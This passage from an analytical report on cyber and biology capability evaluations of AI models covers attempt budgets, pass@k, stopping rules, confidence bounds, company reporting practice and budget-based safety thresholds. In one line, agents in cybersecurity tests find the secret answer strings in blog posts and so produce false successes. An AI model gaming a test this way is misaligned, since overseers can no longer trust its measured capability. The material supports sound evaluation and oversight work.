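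If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. From the same record, an evaluator can then conclude that the risk stays below 1% for only 10 tries. The gap grows for larger campaigns. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million tries, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and 16 million if it is kept. Real attackers often keep some progress, such as a stolen password or a foothold on one machine, so the smaller limit on tries seems more relevant to many cyberattacks.

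Both limits rest on assumptions that the tests don't check:

- The agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts or other routes.
- Its chance of passing a milestone must never exceed the chance measured from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. This rules out learning from failures.
- Campaigns must not share a hidden cause of success. If 8.8% of campaigns had some advantage that made every step succeed, 8.8% of them would complete the task in four tries.

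Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the first assumption, and agents that take notes would violate the second. The limits of 169 and 10 are therefore better read as illustrations of how much depends on resets than as safe attempt budgets.

### How many runs evaluators make

Most evaluations make far fewer attempts than these calculations involve. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports a study of how test settings affect results, with participants from Asia, Africa, Europe, Canada and Australia. In its cybersecurity part, two open models made ten attempts at each task in Cybench and in InterCode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. The limit was 2.5 million tokens, or 5 million in some tests.

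The researchers found that uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be enough to estimate an average, because much of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. They are less adequate for finding rare successes, since a task's success rate could still be as high as 45% after five failures, compared with 26% after ten. On InterCode, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 57%. The report suggests that future exercises use pass@k.

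To estimate the effect of token limits, the researchers counted how many successes in the finished runs would have fit within smaller budgets. They call these results extrapolated, but the results cover only budgets up to the 5 million tokens tested. Returns diminished before 1 million tokens. One model hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit hardly helped because the model spent the extra tokens repeating itself. Newer models have benefited from much larger budgets, so the 1 million figure reflects the abilities of these two models more than the nature of cyber tasks.

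### When to stop

An evaluator can save attempts by deciding after each result whether to continue, but the stopping rule affects what the results mean. Suppose she stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. For a model with a 1% success rate, this estimate averages 4.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high figure. If she instead continues until she has a fixed number of successes *r*, and this takes *N* attempts, the estimate (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1) is right on average for any *r* of at least two. *N*/*r* is also right on average as an estimate of the number of attempts needed per success, so this design is good for estimating that number.

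If an evaluator only needs to know whether the success rate is closer to 1% or 10%, she can use a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each attempt, she compares how likely the results would be under each rate. She stops when they are at least 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other, which gives error rates of about 5%. She can conclude that the rate is closer to 1% after 31 straight failures, or closer to 10% after two successes in the first 19 attempts. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 61.

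An evaluator with many tasks or prompts can move attempts to where they are most informative. Kazdan and colleagues' rule moves them to hard tasks, but once the other tasks have each been solved at least once, all remaining attempts go to tasks the model has never solved, including any impossible ones. Jones and colleagues suggest the opposite for their forecasts, which is to stop sampling prompts that are unlikely to be among the most effective. Singh and Singh warn that such adaptive choices change the statistics, so the analysis must account for them.

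With zero successes, an evaluator can check the bound on the success rate after every attempt and stop whenever she likes. The bound is false only if the model begins with a run of failures that had less than a 5% chance of happening, and checking more often doesn't raise that chance. But this limit no longer holds if she restarts the count after a success. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and after each success the evaluator blames a fault in the test environment, fixes it and begins again. Each new start has a 5% chance of producing 299 failures in a row, so if she keeps going, she will eventually get a record that appears to show a success rate below 1%.

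## What evaluators report and what a safety threshold should use

Readers can calculate bounds like these only if evaluators publish the number of attempts at each task and the limit on each attempt. Companies publish most of their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some cards include much more of this detail than others.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared how seven companies tested for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reported pass@30 on hacking challenges and pass@5 on long virology questions. OpenAI reported pass@12 on hacking challenges and often pass@1 on self-improvement tasks. It used consensus@32, the majority answer from 32 attempts, on multiple-choice biology questions. The institute found no mention of parallel attempts by Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests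 by DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

These choices make scores hard to compare. A model that solves each challenge in 3% of attempts would score 31% on pass@12 and 60% on pass@30.

### Current practice

By late 2026, Anthropic had moved away from pass@k for cyber tests. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports cyber capability results mostly as averages or counts over several attempts. The table lists them alongside the test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI.

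| Test | Attempts per task | Limit on each attempt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 5 in each of two conditions | 300 turns | Average progress, number of full exploits |
| OSS-Fuzz (about 830 entry points in open-source software) | Not stated | Not stated | Number of targets with the top score |
| Firefox 147 (50 kinds of crash) | 5 | Not stated | Share of attempts with a full exploit |
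| ExploitGym (869 known flaws) | Not stated | 2 or 6 hours | Number of exploits at each limit |
| The Last Ones (Kimi K3) | 10 | 100 million tokens | Number of runs that finished the range |

Anthropic gives no token limits or costs for its four tests, so readers can't compare them on a common scale. Its results at two time limits on ExploitGym are the closest it comes to a capability curve.

ExploitGym also counts an exploit only if it uses the flaw the agent was given, and the model under test judges whether it does. This restriction makes sense for measuring one particular skill, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw they got in through.

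On ExploitBench, Anthropic tested persistence separately. In one condition, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. These prompts raised the average number of milestones reached from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, and the higher one is closer to what a determined attacker would get.

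For full exploits, however, Anthropic gives only a combined total of 222 in 410 runs, with ten runs on each of 41 flaws. Those exploits could have come from as few as 23 flaws or from all 41, so the share of flaws exploited within ten attempts is between 56% and 100%.

The Firefox results show when such gaps matter:

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | Possible share of crash types exploited at least once in five attempts |
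|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98% to 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 90% to 100% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 54% to 100% |

The average gives readers nearly all the information for Mythos 5.1, but for Opus 5 they can't tell from it whether retries would help a great deal or not at all. Evaluators could settle this by publishing the number of successes for each type of crash, which would take only 50 numbers per model.

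OpenAI's reporting also varies between tests. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so it must have had little or no chance of solving many of them. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's headline result is a single score of 100%, which can't support this kind of inference.

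Irregular reports both average success rates and counts of challenges solved at least once over several attempts. It reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 30% of the time on medium challenges in FrontierCyber, its test on real systems, and 39% of the time on hard ones. Most of these challenges remained unsolved, so the model must have succeeded in more than 60% of its attempts, on average, at the ones it did solve. On another set, Irregular reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once", a figure that depends much more on the number of attempts than an average success rate does.

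The UK's AISI has gone furthest towards reporting curves of performance against token budget. It now tests leading models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks. At each budget, it reports how hard a task the model can solve and how reliably. This helps readers tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because it ran out of tokens.

### Thresholds without a budget

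If a company never defined a threshold in terms of attempts or money, even a full set of results doesn't show whether a model has crossed it. Under Anthropic's legal compliance framework, a model reaches the upper cyber tier if it can conduct whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt in order to persist. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but noted that it was getting closer to the upper one. Neither the upper tier nor OpenAI's Critical level is defined in terms of attempts or money, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions one condition for the Critical level, that the model has "the appropriate tools and access".

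Biology thresholds have a similar problem. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it.

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a numerical threshold for autonomy. A model reached the threshold if it passed half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding at least 10% of the time. In the terms used here, that is a Cover@0.1 of 50%. The 10% also amounts to a rough budget of ten to twenty attempts, because a model with that success rate will probably succeed at least once in that many.

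### Proposals for better reporting

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing capability as a curve over compute, describing the protocol in full, and comparing generations of models over the same range of budgets. They want the curve to include high budgets, to show what well-funded attackers might achieve, and low budgets, to show what people with little money can do.

A full protocol would include the scaffold, the instructions, the feedback after each answer and the rule for ending an attempt. For a curve, it should also state whether the agent was told its budget. Matching these conditions makes a comparison between two models fair, but it doesn't guarantee that either performed as well as it could. On ExploitBench, for example, Anthropic used the benchmark creators' standard scaffold, although one built for Claude might have produced better results.

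AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" to help evaluators decide how much compute to use. It would find these budgets by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. Evaluators have to test beyond such a budget to know they have reached it. They also have to set the budget again for each model, because a new model may keep making progress at budgets where its predecessor stopped.

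In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluators to fix attempt budgets before testing. Suppose a model fails 19 times and then succeeds on its 20th attempt. An evaluator who picks the budget afterwards could truthfully report either no successes in ten attempts or one success in 20. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

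Evaluators can commit in advance to a rule for when to stop testing instead of an exact number of runs. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, published an example protocol in 2024 that does this. If the 95% confidence interval for a model's performance includes the danger threshold, the evaluator either runs all the tasks again or treats the model as above the threshold. The evaluator repeats this until the interval lies below the threshold, correcting for having looked at the results along the way. Under this rule, a company that runs too few tests has to treat its model as above the threshold, which gives it a reason to run more.

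Evaluators should report costs alongside success rates because the two can rank models differently. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a commercial leaderboard with 100 hacking challenges, had different leaders for total solves, first-attempt solves and cost per solve in November 2026. Claude Opus 5 solved the most challenges, with 22. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, including 17 on its first attempt, more than any other model. Hy4 Flash had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $1.24, but solved only nine. Its cost may be low partly because of which nine it solved.

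Evaluators should also report how much they spent on tasks the model never solved, because an "unsolved" result is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the evaluator stopped after $50 or $50,000.

Evaluators should check why such failures happened before drawing conclusions from them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed records of agents' actions and collected examples from other evaluators. In some tests, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In the airline section of τ-bench, faulty or ambiguous tasks had reduced leading agents' measured pass^5 by nearly half. The records can also reveal false successes, as in some cybersecurity tests where agents had found the secret strings in blog posts.

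Kirgis and colleagues also argue that cutting an agent off early with a token limit makes the measurement wrong if the test is meant to measure general capacity for cyberattacks. The measurement is fine if the test is meant to cover only one model with one scaffold and one budget, but the result may not carry over to an attacker with a different budget. A report should therefore state which of these it measures.

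### Official guidance

In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to elicitation that minimises the risk of missing a capability and that matches what realistic attackers could do. They also commit to giving evaluators enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. In voluntary draft guidance on misuse, the US standards agency NIST asks developers to identify who might misuse a model and consider what those actors could do with it.

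Both approaches start from the attacker, but neither sets a number of attempts, tokens or dollars. A company can therefore follow them and still publish results that outsiders can't compare with anyone else's. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the EU code, and its cyber results have no token limits.

### Which budget a threshold should assume

The argument for using the attacker's budget goes as follows:

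1. A threshold should make a company act before somebody uses its model to cause serious harm.
2. Whether somebody can cause that harm depends partly on how many attempts he can afford.
3. A test that allows fewer attempts than he can afford may miss an attack that he could carry out.
4. The same money will buy more attempts, and better scaffolds, later in the model's life.
5. The threshold should therefore assume what the relevant attacker can afford, plus a margin for cheaper compute and better scaffolds.

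The second premise holds when a failed attempt wastes little besides money. It is weaker for an attack on a guarded network, where one failure may end the attack, or for a laboratory protocol, where each trial takes weeks. In those cases, the threshold should limit the number of real trials, regardless of how many candidates the model can generate beforehand.

Recent prices support the fourth premise. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2, the price of a token from Anthropic's strongest available model fell by more than 60% in about seven months. At that rate, the same money would buy almost five times as many tokens after a year.

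These prices are for successive models, though, and each new model gets its own evaluation. A company that sells access to a model can also test it again before cutting the price. The margin matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them when computing gets cheaper or someone writes a better scaffold.

The margin for scaffolds is harder to quantify, because gains as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3 are difficult to predict. Even an evaluator who has tested several scaffolds may have to repeat the tests when a much better one appears.

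Nobody knows how large a budget attackers will have, so any budget an evaluator chooses involves a guess about them. An evaluator who stops after five attempts and declares a model safe has assumed that attackers will also stop at about five. If the evaluator reports a curve of results across budgets, readers who disagree about the attacker's budget can look up the result for their own estimate. That estimate often doesn't need to be precise, because the decision is the same over a wide range of budgets.

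Evaluators can also set a budget without knowing how much money an attacker has. The ARC Evals protocol gives each task a compute budget of at least twice what the human labour for it would cost. If running the model would cost much more than that, an attacker could save money by hiring people instead, provided he could find people willing to do the work.

This budget can be larger than those evaluators use now. At $100 an hour, a human expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000, so the model would get $4,000. At the price of Mythos 5.2, with 95% of tokens read and 5% written, $4,000 buys about 420 million tokens, more than four times AISI's limit. The protocol assumes that the evaluator saves money by reusing earlier computation, so the budget would buy even more tokens.

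A second objection is that large budgets make every model look dangerous. This can happen on tests with few possible answers, and those tests shouldn't use pass@k. On harder tasks, the budgets tried so far haven't erased the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer SRE-Bench tasks in four attempts than GPT-6 Astra did in one, and neither solved any of FrontierCyber's "elite" challenges. If a model succeeds at a cost that real attackers can afford, it is dangerous in practice.

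The objection is stronger if older models can already do the same thing. Suppose an older, freely available model completes an attack for $1,200 and a new one does it for $1,000. Restricting the new model would prevent little harm. A company could therefore base its threshold on how much more an attacker could do with the new model on the same budget. But it should compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2024. If it compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any of them crossing the threshold.

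The consequences of a false alarm also matter. The 2024 protocol suggests that the first response to crossing a threshold should often be to pause and test more thoroughly, before paying for expensive protections. A generous attempt budget does little harm if crossing the threshold only leads to more testing, but a company has more reason to insist on a realistic budget if crossing it stops a release.

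A third objection is that the budget has to stay fixed if evaluators want to track trends over time. If they raise the token limit each year, some of the apparent progress will come from the larger limit. This is a good reason to keep reporting results at a fixed token budget, but not to base the safety threshold on that budget. Evaluators can use the same runs for both purposes if they set a high limit and estimate the result at the old limit from the capability curve.

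The case for using the attacker's budget seems stronger overall, because a safety threshold is about harm and the main alternative measures progress. The biggest remaining difficulty is paying for all the failed attempts needed to rule out success in a long campaign. A workable policy therefore has to state what happens when the tests are too small to show whether a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI took the cautious approach when its preliminary results for Astra couldn't rule out the Critical level.

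### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten cyber tasks, making 50 independent attempts at each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. She fixed these numbers in advance, and her verifier makes no mistakes.

| Task | Successes in 50 attempts | Average cost of an attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | 45 | $4 | $4.44 |
| 3 | 30 | $6 | $10 |
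| 4 | 20 | $8 | $20 |
| 5 | 10 | $12 | $60 |
| 6 | 5 | $15 | $150 |
| 7 | 1 | $20 | $1,000 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0 each | $30 | None after $1,500 on each |

The tests cost $7,850, of which $4,500 went on the three tasks the model never solved. The model succeeded in 161 of 500 attempts, so pass@1 is 32.2%. The unbiased formula gives a pass@10 of 58.0%, and pass@50 is 70%.

She also recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, which gives a curve:

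| Tokens per attempt | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 3 |
| 5 million | 20% | 5 |
| 25 million | 30% | 6 |
| 50 million | 32.2% | 7 |

The last doubling added 2.2 points, or 7.3 points per tenfold increase, well above the cut-off of 1 that McFadyen and colleagues used for a plateau. The number of tasks solved was also still rising. So the evaluator hasn't found a minimum informative budget, and 32.2% is a lower bound on what longer attempts would achieve.

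For tasks 8, 9 and 10, 50 failures on each task mean that its single-attempt success rate is at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. At $30 per attempt, a success on any one of them would therefore cost at least $515 on average with this set-up. The next table shows what an attacker who can retry freely could expect from different budgets. The last column can be higher than the column for task 7 because it is an upper bound, while the other columns are estimates.

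| Attacker's budget for one target | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8, 9 or 10 (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 83% | 47% | 10% | 16% |
| $1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 64% | 86% |
| $10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the company sets its threshold at a 50% chance that a criminal who can spend $300 per target completes an attack. The model far exceeds that threshold on task 5. On task 6, $300 would pay for 20 attempts, giving the model an 88% chance of success. A more precise estimate of the criminal's budget would not change the conclusion for either task.

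For task 7, by contrast, the result depends on the margin allowed for cheaper compute. The criminal could afford 15 attempts, which gives him a 26% chance of success, below the threshold. With a fivefold margin he could afford 75 attempts and would have a 78% chance, above the threshold. But these figures are based on a single success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the chance of success in 75 attempts could be anywhere from 4% to almost 100%. Another 250 attempts at task 7 would cost about $5,000 and narrow this range considerably.

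More testing would help less with task 8. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with $10,000 has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, the evaluator would need about 9,500 failures in a row, which would cost about $284,000. The company would have to pay for that, find another argument for safety, or treat the model as able to complete the task.

| Decision | Figure to use | Result for the invented model |
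|---|---|---|
| What to expect from one ordinary attempt | Single-attempt success rate on that task | 100% on task 1, about 2% on task 7 |
| Whether it is more skilled than an earlier model | Both models' curves with the same scaffold and limits | 10% to 32.2%, to set against the earlier model's curve |
| How many of these tasks an attacker would complete with ten tries at each | pass@10 | 58% |
| Whether a particular attack is affordable | Cost per success, and chance of success within the attacker's budget | $150 on task 6, and an 88% chance with $300 |
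| Whether an attack can be ruled out | Upper bound for unsolved tasks | Not for an attacker with $1,000 |
| Whether to test longer attempts | Slope at the end of the curve | Yes, it is still rising |
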